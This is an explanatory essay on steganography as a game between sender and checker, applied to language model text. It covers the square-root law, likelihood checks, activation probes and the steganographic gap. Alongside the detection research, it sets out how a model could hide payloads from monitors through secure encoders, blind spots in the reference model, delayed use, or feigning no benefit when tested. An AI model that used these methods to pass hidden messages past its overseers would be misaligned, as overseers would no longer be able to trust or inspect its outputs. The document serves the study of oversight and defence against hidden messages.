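In *Game Theory and Adaptive Steganography*, Schöttle and Böhme treat hiding and checking as a game in which each player's best choice depends on the other's. The cover is a list of n symbols, such as the brightness values of pixels. The cover is heterogeneous if the divergence caused by a single change depends on where the sender makes it. One position is more suitable than another if changing it produces a more probable cover.

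Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so the sender has to estimate suitability with a practical formula, called the adaptivity criterion. A popular one is local variance, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The game then goes as follows:

1. The source produces a cover, and the sender changes exactly k of its symbols.
2. A coin toss decides whether the checker receives the original or the altered version.
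3. The checker, who knows the method and the criterion, estimates which positions the sender would have preferred, inspects some of them and gives a verdict.

The checker tries to minimise the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, and the sender tries to maximise it. Guessing gives an average error of 50%.

The sender can always change the k most suitable positions, which Schöttle and Böhme call naive adaptive embedding, or can use all positions equally often. Mixed strategies fall between these two, choosing positions at random but favouring the suitable ones. The checker has similar options. Changes are easiest to spot in the least suitable positions, but a checker who inspects only the k least suitable will never look at a changed one if the sender uses fewer than half the positions and always picks the most suitable.

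An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

### Two positions and one change

The smallest version of the game has two positions, with two possible words at each. The more likely word has a probability of 0.6 at the first position and 0.75 at the second. The sender has to swap the word at one position for its alternative. The checker looks at one position and declares a payload if the less likely word is there.

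If the sender changed the first position and the checker looks there, the checker sees the less likely word 60% of the time instead of 40%, so its average error is 40%. If both choose the second position, the average error is 25%. If the checker looks at the position the sender left alone, the error is 50%, because each word there has the same probability whether or not the sender hid anything.

| How often the sender uses the first position | Error if the checker looks at the first | Error if the checker looks at the second |
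|---|---|---|
| Always | 40% | 50% |
| Half the time | 45% | 37.5% |
| Five times in seven | 42.9% | 42.9% |

A checker who knows the sender's strategy will choose whichever column has the lower error. Always using the first position therefore holds the error to 40%, and spreading the changes evenly holds it to 37.5%. The sender does best by making the two columns equal. Let g₁ and g₂ be the amounts by which looking at a changed position lowers the error from 50%, which are 10 and 25 percentage points here. If the sender uses the first position with probability a, the columns are equal when

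$$a\,g_1=(1-a)\,g_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{g_2}{g_1+g_2}=\frac{0.25}{0.35}=\frac57$$

In equilibrium, the checker also looks at the first position five times in seven. Schöttle and Böhme prove that this is the only equilibrium. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because if the sender always used one position, the checker would always look there, and the sender would then switch to the other.

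In the general version, a position can have many possible values, each t times as likely as the one below it. Looking at a changed position then gives an error of 1/(t + 1), regardless of the number of values. The example corresponds to t = 1.5 and t = 3.

If both words at the first position are equally likely, swapping them leaves no trace, so g₁ is zero and the formula has the sender always use that position. If the two positions are equally revealing, the sender should use each one half the time. In every other case the best strategy lies between these two.

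If the checker plays the equilibrium strategy, the error is 42.9% whatever the sender chooses, so the sender gains nothing by favouring uncertain positions. The sender still has to mix its choices in the right proportions, because otherwise the checker could switch to a more damaging strategy.

### A checker who weighs every position

Looking at one position out of two is an artificial restriction. Johnson, Schöttle and colleagues, in *Adaptive Steganography and Steganalysis with Fixed-Size Embedding*, remove it and let the checker use the whole sequence. With the same two positions, the sender's best strategy is to use the first one six times in seven:

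| How often the sender uses the first position | Error of a checker who sees one position | Error of a checker who sees both |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Five times in seven | 42.9% | 40.4% |
| Six times in seven | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Always | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Against the better-equipped checker, the sender should use the uncertain position more often, but not every time. A sender that minimised Cachin's divergence instead of the checker's error would use it even more often, about 91% of the time.

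At a rate of six times in seven, the combination of the likelier word at the first position and the less likely word at the second is equally common with and without a payload. The checker has to choose its verdict on this combination at random, calling it a payload four times in seven, because a fixed verdict would give the sender a reason to change strategy. Johnson and colleagues note that real detectors may be suboptimal when positions differ in predictability, because they always give the same verdict on the same input.

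For longer sequences, they prove that, under mild conditions, hiding only in the k least predictable positions is never an equilibrium. If the sender did this, the checker's best test would ignore all the other positions. The sender could then move a change from a position the checker watches to one it ignores, even the most predictable one, and the checker would miss more payloads. In *Bitspotting*, an earlier version of this work, Johnson, Schöttle and colleagues conjectured that the sender must use every position at least occasionally, but left the proof for later. Computing the actual strategies is hard because even with five two-way positions, the checker has more than four billion possible rules for sorting sequences into innocent and guilty.

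One condition is that payloads are not too rare. If fewer than 40% of the sequences in the two-position example had a payload, a checker who wanted the most correct verdicts would call every sequence innocent, and the sender could safely use the first position every time. Larger payloads can meet the condition even when they are rarer. If one text in ten thousand had a payload, 23 changes at positions as uncertain as the first would be enough. The game also treats a missed payload and a false accusation as equally bad, which a real checker might not.

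The checker's calculation is simpler if the sender decides independently whether to change each position. Schöttle, Laszka and colleagues show in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Content-Adaptive Steganography with Independent Embedding* that the checker's best rule is then to give each position a weight, add up the weights of the positions where the more likely word appears, and declare a payload if the total is too low. If the sender changes each position with 10% probability, a position with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 gets about three times the weight of one with 0.6 and 0.4. A position the sender never uses gets no weight.

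### Working out where the sender would hide

All these strategies assume that the checker can tell which positions the sender prefers. In images this is usually easy. Schöttle and Böhme cite measurements in which a checker identified more than 98% of the positions by recalculating the local variance from the altered image. They also cite detectors that caught several of the best hiding methods more often by examining only the most likely positions, or by giving those positions more weight. Rough knowledge of the positions worked almost as well as exact knowledge.

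To study less favourable cases, they add a recovery rate r, the probability that the checker ranks the two positions correctly. When r is 1/2, the checker is guessing, so the sender should always use the more suitable position. For any higher r, they find that the sender's best strategy and the checker's error are the same as with perfect recovery. The checker makes up for ranking mistakes by looking more often at the position that seems more suitable.

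This compensation has a limit that their theorem does not account for. In the example, the checker has to look at the first position five times in seven, or about 71% of the time. A checker who ranks the positions correctly only 60% of the time cannot look at the first one more than 60% of the time. For that case, the theorem's formula gives a probability of 1.57 for inspecting the apparently better position, which is impossible. The sender can then use the first position every time, and the checker's error rises to 44%. Naive adaptive embedding is therefore optimal whenever recovery is poor enough, even if recovery is still better than guessing.

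Senders can lower the recovery rate by using information the checker lacks to choose positions. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) describes this for JPEG compression, which rounds the numbers that represent a picture. For example, 4.49 and 4.02 both round to 4. Storing 4.49 as 5 instead adds hardly any error, while storing 4.02 as 5 adds a lot. A sender who has the original picture can tell which 4 is better to change, but a checker who has only the compressed file can't.

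The intended reader sees two fours as well, so the sender also needs a code that works without telling the reader which positions changed. *Wet paper codes* do this. Suppose three symbols stand for the bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the message consists of two bits:

$$m_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad m_2=x_2+x_3\qquad(\text{where }1+1=0)$$

If the symbols are 1, 0, 1, they encode the message 1, 1. To send 0, 1 without changing the first symbol, the sender changes the other two and transmits 1, 1, 0. The reader does the two additions without knowing that the first symbol was off limits. The same code works if either of the other symbols is off limits instead.

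This weakens one premise of the argument that a capable model could use blind spots. The premise was that the reader must find the same places as the sender, but a sender with a suitable program could in principle avoid this. However, the code works by adjusting a finished cover, and changing one word in a text can make later words less suitable.

### Uncertain places in text

None of these papers solves the game for language models, so applying it to text is an inference. The conclusions differ between positions where the reference model is uncertain and positions chosen because of what that model does not know.

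Suppose a sender hides bits wherever the reference model's entropy is high. The checker has the same model and can calculate the same entropies. Hiding bits in an image can slightly change the local variance that a checker would measure, but the entropy at a position in a text depends only on the preceding tokens. The checker can see those tokens, so it can recover the entropy exactly. The main exception is when the sender had a prompt or other context that the checker lacks.

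The checker needs to know the word probabilities as well as where to look. In the game, it knows that the likelier word has a probability of 0.6 or 0.75. The reference model's entropy marks the obscure painter's birth year as a likely hiding place, but giving the date more weight in the likelihood test would not help. The entropy can still help the checker decide which of the biography's facts to look up.

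Now suppose that the reference model gives both words a probability of 1/2 at each of the game's two positions, while the capable model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at the first position and 0.75 and 0.25 at the second. The reference model's probabilities don't rank the positions, so r is 1/2 and the sender can always use the first. These probabilities also don't show which word is more likely, so the checker's error is 50% at either position and the sender would do just as well using the second.

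Other evidence could improve the ranking. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes to recognise missing knowledge, and these ranked pairs of tokens correctly up to 94% of the time. In a two-position game, that figure would be r. It would be high enough to make the sender in the example mix positions, but only if the checker also knew what ordinary text looks like at those positions.

The analogy with images is imperfect. In the game, the sender starts with an existing cover and must make a fixed number of changes, each of which makes a predictable symbol less predictable. A language model writes its text from scratch, so a secure encoder has no finished cover to alter. It can hide information perfectly at any position, and the only benefit of preferring uncertain places is a higher payload per token. The game matters for senders who force bits into their text or steer it imperfectly.

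It also treats positions as independent and assumes that both players know the probabilities at each one. In text, an early word affects the probabilities of all later words. The checker knows q but perhaps little about p, while the capable model has p and may have to guess q.

### The square-root law

The game concerns a single text or picture. A sender who keeps hiding messages imperfectly faces a further limit, because the checker's evidence accumulates. Under the *square-root law*, the safe payload grows only with the square root of the amount of cover, so a sender with four times as much text can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk. Anderson suspected something like this in 1996, when he wrote that the safe rate of hiding "might even tend to zero". Andrew Ker later derived a square-root law for messages spread over many pictures, and Filler, building on joint work with Ker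 and Jessica Fridrich, proved one for a single cover.

The committee reports show why it holds. A checker who recognises the committee will expect a particular word, which appears in 90% of ordinary reports. If a payload bit determines the word in k of n reports, and the checker doesn't know which ones, the expected word appears about 0.4k fewer times. In ordinary reports, the count has a standard deviation of 0.3√n. With 10,000 reports, 88 payload bits lower the count by about 35, only slightly more than the standard deviation of 30. At the same rate, a million reports would carry 8,800 payload bits, which would lower the count by about 3,520, while the standard deviation would be only 300.

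The divergence gives the same result. If a is the ordinary frequency of the expected word and k is small compared with n, the total evidence is approximately

$$D\approx\frac{k^2}{n}\cdot\frac{(a-\tfrac12)^2}{2a(1-a)\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

Spreading the same k bits over twice as many reports halves the change in each report's probabilities. That cuts the evidence per report to a quarter, and since there are twice as many reports, the total falls by half. The total stays constant if k² grows in proportion to the number of reports, n.

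The next table shows how many bits a sender could hide before the evidence totaled one bit. At that point, a checker would still get more than a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

| How often the checker identifies the committee correctly | Payload in 10,000 reports | Payload in 1,000,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 88 bits | 880 bits |
| 80% | 215 bits | 2,150 bits |
| 60% | 726 bits | 7,260 bits |
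| 50% (guessing) | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

In the last row, the checker knows nothing about the committee, so the law does not restrict the sender. If the checker knows even a little about the committees, the square root law applies, and better knowledge only lowers the constant multiplying the square root. Filler makes the same point in general terms. The checker only needs a detector that beats guessing, not exact knowledge of the distribution of covers.

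Filler's proof distinguishes three cases. If the number of changes grows faster than √n, a checker can eventually make both kinds of error as rare as desired. If it grows more slowly, the total divergence shrinks to zero. If it grows in proportion to √n, the divergence approaches a constant. He proves this first for independent coin flips and then for Markov chains with a memory of one symbol. Language has much longer dependencies, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

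Strictly, the law limits the number of changes, not the number of bits, and the sender can also convey information by choosing *which* symbols to change. In the first row of the table, forcing 88 bits into 10,000 reports changes the word in about 44 of them. There are so many ways to choose those 44 that the choice itself could convey up to about 400 bits. For a million reports the limit is about 5,600 bits, so a hundred times as much text can hold about fourteen times as much information, instead of ten.

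*The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (2008) reports that experiments with images fit the law closely across three hiding methods and four ways of detecting them. For one JPEG method, Filler plots the largest payload that keeps a detector's error at 10% or 25%. The payload grows as the picture's size raised to the power of 0.53 or 0.54, where an exact square root would give 0.5.

The law does not apply to perfect hiding, because no position adds evidence and the payload can grow in proportion to the text. A capable model with a secure encoder could therefore hide bits at a constant rate indefinitely. A model that favours certain words without matching its ordinary probabilities would eventually be detected at that rate, provided that someone keeps its texts and checks them together.

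### When the players use different detectors

Recent work on images has found that a sender's safe payload can grow faster than the square root of the number of pictures, even without perfect hiding. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) studies a sender who spreads a payload over many pictures and uses a trained detector to decide how much to put in each. When the sender and checker use the same detector, the safe payload grows with the number of pictures to the power of about 0.8. A hundred times as many pictures then hold about forty times the payload, compared with ten times under square-root growth.

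They attribute this to pictures that barely affect the detector's score even when they are full of hidden data. A larger collection contains more of them, so the sender can be choosier. Ker's version of the law for adaptive hiding assumes there isn't much of this free space, an assumption that is more reasonable for single pixels than for whole pictures. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography*, an earlier study of senders and checkers who both play their equilibrium strategies, also found that Ker's version did not seem tight enough for pictures of realistic size. In text, freely interchangeable words would provide similar free space.

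Dworetzky and Fridrich then gave the sender and the checker different detectors. SRNet is a neural network, and SRM is an older, weaker detector based on hand-designed statistics. A cautious sender divided the payload so that each picture shifted the output of the sender's own detector by about the same amount. A greedy sender completely filled the pictures that shifted it least. The table gives the growth exponent for collections of 16 to 4,096 pictures, with the checker's error held at 20%.

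| Sender's detector | Checker's detector | Cautious sender | Greedy sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRNet | SRNet | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| SRM | SRNet | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| SRM | SRM | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| SRNet | SRM | 0.78 | 0.67 |

A sender who relied on the weak detector against a strong checker lost the most. When the checker's detector was another neural network, the greedy sender's exponent fell to 0.13, so a hundred times as many pictures would hold less than twice the payload. The greedy sender also did worse when the checker had the weaker detector, because the pictures that one detector scored as safest were not the safest against the other. The cautious sender lost nothing in that case.

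Dworetzky and Fridrich advise checkers to keep their detectors secret and different from the sender's. The likelihood check is vulnerable if its reference model is public, because a sender who guesses which model it is can calculate the exact scores the checker will see. If the results for images carry over to text, a checker would do better to keep the choice of model secret, and a sender who relied heavily on one model's weaknesses would risk choosing places that another model predicts well.

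## Tests that use more than one model's likelihood

A checker who replaces one secret reference model with another still judges each text by a single number. Other tests use the order of the scores, the words themselves, the internal activity of the model that wrote them, or the text's effect on a reader. These tests can detect payloads that leave the likelihood unchanged, but they need extra resources, such as labelled examples or a second reader.

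### Scores at each position

An average doesn't show where the surprising words occurred. Suppose ordinary sentences average 4 bits per word in the first half and 2 bits in the second, because the opening makes the rest easier to predict. An encoder that produces 3 bits per word throughout has the same overall average, but a checker who averages each position over many sentences will find that every one differs from ordinary text by one bit.

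In 2021, Yi and colleagues also calculated each word's perplexity, which is one divided by its probability, and averaged it at each word position, separately for their film reviews and their stegotexts. The two sets of averages clearly differed. One of their classifiers, which had first learned to compress ordinary sentences into lists of numbers and reconstruct them, was 96.2% accurate against one coding method at one hidden bit per word, 95.0% at two and 93.2% at three.

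The larger payloads were slightly harder to detect, probably for the same reason as in the Psic effect. With more candidate words to choose from, the encoder produced less predictable text, which was closer to ordinary writing.

Detectors have lagged behind the hiding methods they look for. Of the 60 detectors that Yan and colleagues reviewed, only five can use large language models. One gives ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asks it to classify a new sentence. Another combines a language model with a database of everyday facts to catch logical inconsistencies in social media posts. A detector like this might flag a biography in which a painter exhibits her work before she was born, even if it had no record of either date.

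Most of the 60 studies used the same collections of tweets and film reviews, which are now old. Researchers typically make the stegotexts by giving a model the openings of human sentences to continue, so here too a classifier can score well by recognising machine writing. Comparing stegotexts with ordinary samples from the same model would remove this shortcut.

Scores at each position can't reveal a payload that leaves all of them unchanged. The smaller model gives every possible birth year for the obscure painter 3 bits of surprisal, wherever the date appears. The Binoculars ratio doesn't help for the same reason. A classifier that reads the words could learn the painter's real dates, or the habits of the two kinds of committee, but only from training examples that contain them. It can't learn to detect a secure encoder's word choices.

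Text from such an encoder may still be detectable in other ways. Yan and colleagues note that programs usually stop writing as soon as they have hidden the whole message, which can leave the text with an obviously unnatural ending. A proof that covers only how each token is chosen doesn't rule this out.

### A better-informed reference model

A stronger reference model helps detect hidden information when the smaller model lacks the relevant knowledge, such as the painter's dates or the committees' habits. It doesn't help detect a payload hidden securely in a choice between several acceptable options.

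A checker that uses only a reference model's likelihoods can miss a payload even if the model is perfect. In the four-word example, for instance, the encoder replaced the fourth word with the third, which was equally likely.

A likelihood check that uses the probabilities of the model that wrote the text can miss a payload, because those probabilities may already reflect it. Suppose the model hides a bit by giving "begin" a probability of 95% where its ordinary text would use "begin" and "start" equally often. The check would then pass "begin" as a very likely word. A copy of the model known not to hide information would give each word 50%. A checker could find the difference by comparing the two models' probabilities, but ordinary tuning also makes models favour one wording over another.

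Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, argue that comparing perplexity and KL divergence is uninformative when someone has fine-tuned a model to leak secrets. In their experiments, which hid one bit per token, both measures usually stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning.

Their theoretical example seems to allow 10 hidden bits per token with a divergence of only 0.038 bits. It divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups and uses the payload to choose one. The calculation assumes that the required word is always the second most likely, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.5 for the first, but that word belongs to only one group. If the remaining probability of 0.2 is spread evenly over the other groups, each has a probability of about 1 in 5,000. Nearly every token would then have a surprisal of more than 12 bits under the original model, which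 a likelihood check would easily detect. The example therefore does not show that innocent and malicious fine-tuning are hard to separate at high payloads, although they are at low ones.

### Probes of the writing model

Westphal and colleagues propose looking for the payload in the model's internal activity instead. They tested models fine-tuned to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt by encoding it as 32 bits, one in each token of the answer. Their checker could inspect the model but did not have the key.

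The researchers ran the fine-tuned models and the originals on 1,000 prompts that contained known secrets and were written in a different style from the fine-tuning data. They trained a separate linear probe to predict the bit at each of the 32 positions. In the final layer, the probes identified 95–100% of the bits in most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% in the originals. The researchers also used a second kind of probe to try to recover the secret directly, without using information about how the model encoded it. It also did better on the fine-tuned models, though the difference was smaller.

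These models had learned almost nothing except to leak secrets, which could have made them unusually easy to detect. So Westphal and colleagues trained other models on a mixture of 75% leaking examples and 25% ordinary instructions. The probes for individual bits were at least 96% accurate in 15 of 16 cases.

High accuracy is expected in the final layer, because that layer determines the next token and the token encodes the bit. As a stricter test, the researchers scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The probes for individual bits then distinguished the fine-tuned models from the originals in only three of eight comparisons. The probes for the secret still did better on the fine-tuned models than on the originals, except on Ministral 8B when the researchers had retrained all its parameters.

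Probes could detect a payload in a free choice even when s equals p. If the model itself chooses "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1, its internal activity has to differ between the two cases before the word appears, even if each word appears half the time. But if a separate program chooses the word from the model's probabilities, as in the provably secure schemes, the model's activity before the choice is the same for either bit.

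To train a probe, the checker also needs examples in which the hidden information is known. The checker can easily put secrets in test prompts, but will find it harder to guess what a model might hide on its own initiative. Westphal and colleagues warn that future training methods may avoid detection by linear probes. A checker who has only the text cannot use probes.

### How the steganographic gap works

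Hidden information usually has a purpose, such as helping a reader answer a question or coordinate an action. Anwar and colleagues therefore look for payloads through their effects, which they measure with the steganographic gap, an extension of V-information.

The checker chooses a task with an input X, a correct answer Y and a scoring rule. The *receiver*, who may know the code, attempts the task with and without the suspicious text Z. The *sentinel*, a trusted reader of similar ability who does not know the code, does the same. If U is the best average score a reader can achieve, the usable information in the text is the improvement it brings to each reader:

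$$I_{\text{rec}}=U_{\text{rec}}(Y\mid X,Z)-U_{\text{rec}}(Y\mid X),\qquad I_{\text{sen}}=U_{\text{sen}}(Y\mid X,Z)-U_{\text{sen}}(Y\mid X)$$

The gap is the difference between the two improvements, and the normalised gap divides it by the receiver's improvement:

$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}},\qquad \tilde\Delta=1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

For example, suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The receiver improves by 50 percentage points and the sentinel by 10, so the gap is 40 points. The normalised gap is 40/50 = 0.8, which means the sentinel did not get four fifths of the benefit the receiver got from the text.

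The method has three conditions:

1. The checker can intercept the text and show it to both readers.
2. The checker can see how they respond without letting them do anything irreversible.
3. The hidden information affects their responses during the test.

Anwar and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning generally meets all three conditions. Other models can read the reasoning, the checker can run any resulting actions in an isolated environment, and the model normally uses its reasoning straight away.

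### Code words for coin flips

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a small model to track a coin through a series of flips and say whether it ended on heads or tails. The first reasoned in ordinary words. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model wrote its reasoning and then answered from it, so it was both the sender and the receiver.

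| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 0.92 |
| Two code words | No code words | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
| Any version | Same version | About 0 |

The sentinel lacked two code words in both the second and third rows, but the gap was much smaller in the third. A reader who already knows "Sun" and "Moon" can perhaps work out the other two words from how the receiver uses them. The number of code words the sentinel lacks is therefore a poor measure of what it can do.

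Longer reasoning also reduced the gap. Anwar and colleagues extended two sentinels' reasoning by repeatedly adding the word "Wait". The more the sentinels wrote, the more often they explicitly worked out that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. A large gap may therefore disappear when the sentinel reasons for longer.

In another experiment, a model learned to rewrite the four-word reasoning so that the sentinel could use it, without changing the receiver's answers. The rewriting made the hidden information readable instead of removing it, so the sentinel's improvement rose from 3.5 percentage points to 48 while the receiver's stayed at 51. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06.

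### Why the gap can detect perfect hiding

Suppose a sender knows the answer to a yes-or-no question and hides it in the choice between two equally likely words, "begin" and "start". A fresh secret coin flip decides which word means yes in each text, so each word appears half the time whatever the answer is. The distribution s therefore equals p, and no test of the text alone can detect the payload. The receiver knows the coin flip and can always answer correctly, while the sentinel can only guess. Reading the text raises the receiver's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the sentinel's by zero, so the normalised gap is 1.

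The test succeeds because it compares responses with the correct answer instead of comparing the text with ordinary text. The word reveals the answer to anyone who has the key but gives no information about it to anyone else.

Anwar and colleagues connect this with Cachin's definition by making the task itself a question about whether a text has a payload. They assume that half the texts do, that the receiver always knows which ones, and that the sentinel uses the best possible statistical test. The normalised gap is then

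$$\tilde\Delta=1-\text{total variation distance between } p \text{ and } s$$

In this special case, the gap reaches its maximum of 1 under perfect security, when the distance is zero and statistical tests fail completely. If ordinary text and stegotext never overlap, the sentinel can identify every payload too, so the gap is zero.

The usefulness of the hidden information matters more than its amount. A single bit can produce the maximum gap if it identifies the correct answer. Irrelevant information produces no gap, even if it is a thousand bits long. For example, a watermark that identifies the company behind a model doesn't help anyone solve a mathematics problem.

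### Signals that anyone can read

A model can also communicate through tone, without a secret code. In a test with invented loan applications, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to describe Welsh applicants positively and English applicants negatively without naming their nationality. In the data, nationality was related to the loan decision, so the tone helped predict who would get a loan.

With the summaries, the trained model and its untrained original both predicted about 88% of the decisions correctly. The original improved about twice as much because it started from a lower accuracy, so the normalised gap was −1. When the models had to identify the applicant's nationality, neither benefited from the summary, so the difference between their improvements was zero. Neither task showed a positive gap, as expected for a signal that any capable reader can use. Checking for biased summaries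 would therefore require a separate test.

Anwar and colleagues also planted private codes in loan summaries. One code used "employment" for one nationality and "job" for the other. A reader trained on this code predicted every decision, while a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries got 73% right. The gap was positive for all six codes they tried.

They also tested whether paraphrasing would expose the codes by making the receiver worse at reading them. After a light paraphrase, the receiver still got 84% of decisions right from the "employment" and "job" code. Another code used favourable or unfavourable interpretations of the same facts, and the receiver's accuracy stayed at 100% even after heavy paraphrasing. Heavy paraphrasing also introduced errors, in one case changing an applicant's annual expenses to monthly ones. A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing could therefore mean that the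 paraphrase had removed the payload or damaged the summary.

### The wrong task or the wrong moment

The gap can only detect information that helps with the chosen task. Anwar and colleagues showed this by enciphering the words, but not the numbers, in the sentinel's copy of reasoning about school mathematics problems. The gap was only 0.7 percentage points when the task was to give the answer, because the sentinel could work from the numbers, but it was 44.8 points when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated.

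Testing on more tasks helps, but for any finite list, a sender can choose a payload that is irrelevant to all of them. The payload may also depend on information missing from the test. Suppose the answer to a question is 0 or 1, and the hidden bit is 0 if the answer matches tomorrow's coin flip and 1 if it does not. The receiver can decode the bit today but can't use it without the coin flip, so today's gap is zero. After the flip, the same bit reveals the answer. A receiver that waits until after the test to act on a message would also escape detection.

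A receiver that detects the test could also perform as if the text had not helped. It would have to match the sentinel's improvement fairly closely, because showing no benefit from a useful text would look suspicious. Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels, which would make the improvement to match harder to guess.

### Finding a comparable reader

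The test needs a sentinel that matches the receiver in everything except knowledge of the code. With a weaker sentinel, the test can miss a real payload, because ordinary, readable reasoning may help the sentinel more than the receiver. In another experiment on school mathematics, Anwar and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter receiver with a 3-billion-parameter sentinel. This time they wrote the numbers as words so that they could encipher those too.

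| Words enciphered for the sentinel | Receiver's improvement | Sentinel's improvement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 points | 77.9 points | −19.1 points |
| 25% | 58.2 points | 60.7 points | −2.5 points |
| 30% | 58.3 points | 55.3 points | 3.0 points |

With fully readable reasoning, both models got more than 90% of the answers right, but the smaller one had started at 15% and the larger one at 32%. The smaller model therefore improved more, which made the gap negative enough to hide the effect of enciphering a quarter of the words. The normalised gap has the same problem because it uses the same improvements.

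A weak sentinel can also cause a false alarm. If a text contains a noisy but openly readable clue, the receiver may use it to improve its accuracy from 50% to 69%, while a sentinel too weak to interpret the clue stays at 50%, leaving a 19-point gap even though nothing is hidden. Even a capable sentinel may do badly if the writing style is unfamiliar. In one of the loan tests, the sentinel's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote the summary in its own style, so much of the original gap did not come from the code.

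This condition is especially hard to meet when the checker trusts a model because it is weak. The smaller reference model, an obvious choice of sentinel, may be unable to use openly stated information. A copy of the capable model would match the receiver's ability, but it might also know the code. The coin-flip experiment illustrates this danger, because the gaps between identical versions were near zero even though two of those versions were using code words.

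A model from the same family may also be able to read some of the cipher. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write enciphered reasoning about programs with a secret trigger. After 5,000 training examples, the trained model could recover the trigger from its own reasoning 87% of the time. Ordinary GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time, and the newer GPT-5 only 30%. The gap was 9 percentage points with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel and 56 with GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that ordinary GPT-4.1 may have shared tendencies with the trained model that helped it read the cipher, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have held it back.

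They recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability. A gap that remains with highly capable sentinels is stronger evidence of a code than one that appears only with weak sentinels. But a checker who distrusts all highly capable models still has to decide which of them to rely on.

### Which tests can find which payloads

The final table assumes that the checker has enough text and the resources each test requires. "Possible" in the last two columns means that the result depends on more than the blind spot. A probe works only if the model encodes the payload itself and the checker has examples where it knows the hidden information. The steganographic gap requires a comparable sentinel and a task that the payload affects during the test.

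| Where the payload is | Smaller model's scores at each position | Trained text classifier | Better-informed model's likelihood | Activation probe | Steganographic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose different scores cancel in the average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Equally likely words used in the wrong proportions | No | Yes | No | Possible | Possible |
| Free choices made by a secure external program | No | No | No | No | Possible |
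| Free choices made by the model with s equal to p | No | No | No | Possible | Possible |
| Facts the smaller model does not know | No | If it has learned the facts | If it knows the facts | Possible | Possible |
| Patterns the smaller model cannot recognise | No | If its examples show the pattern | If it recognises the pattern | Possible | Possible |
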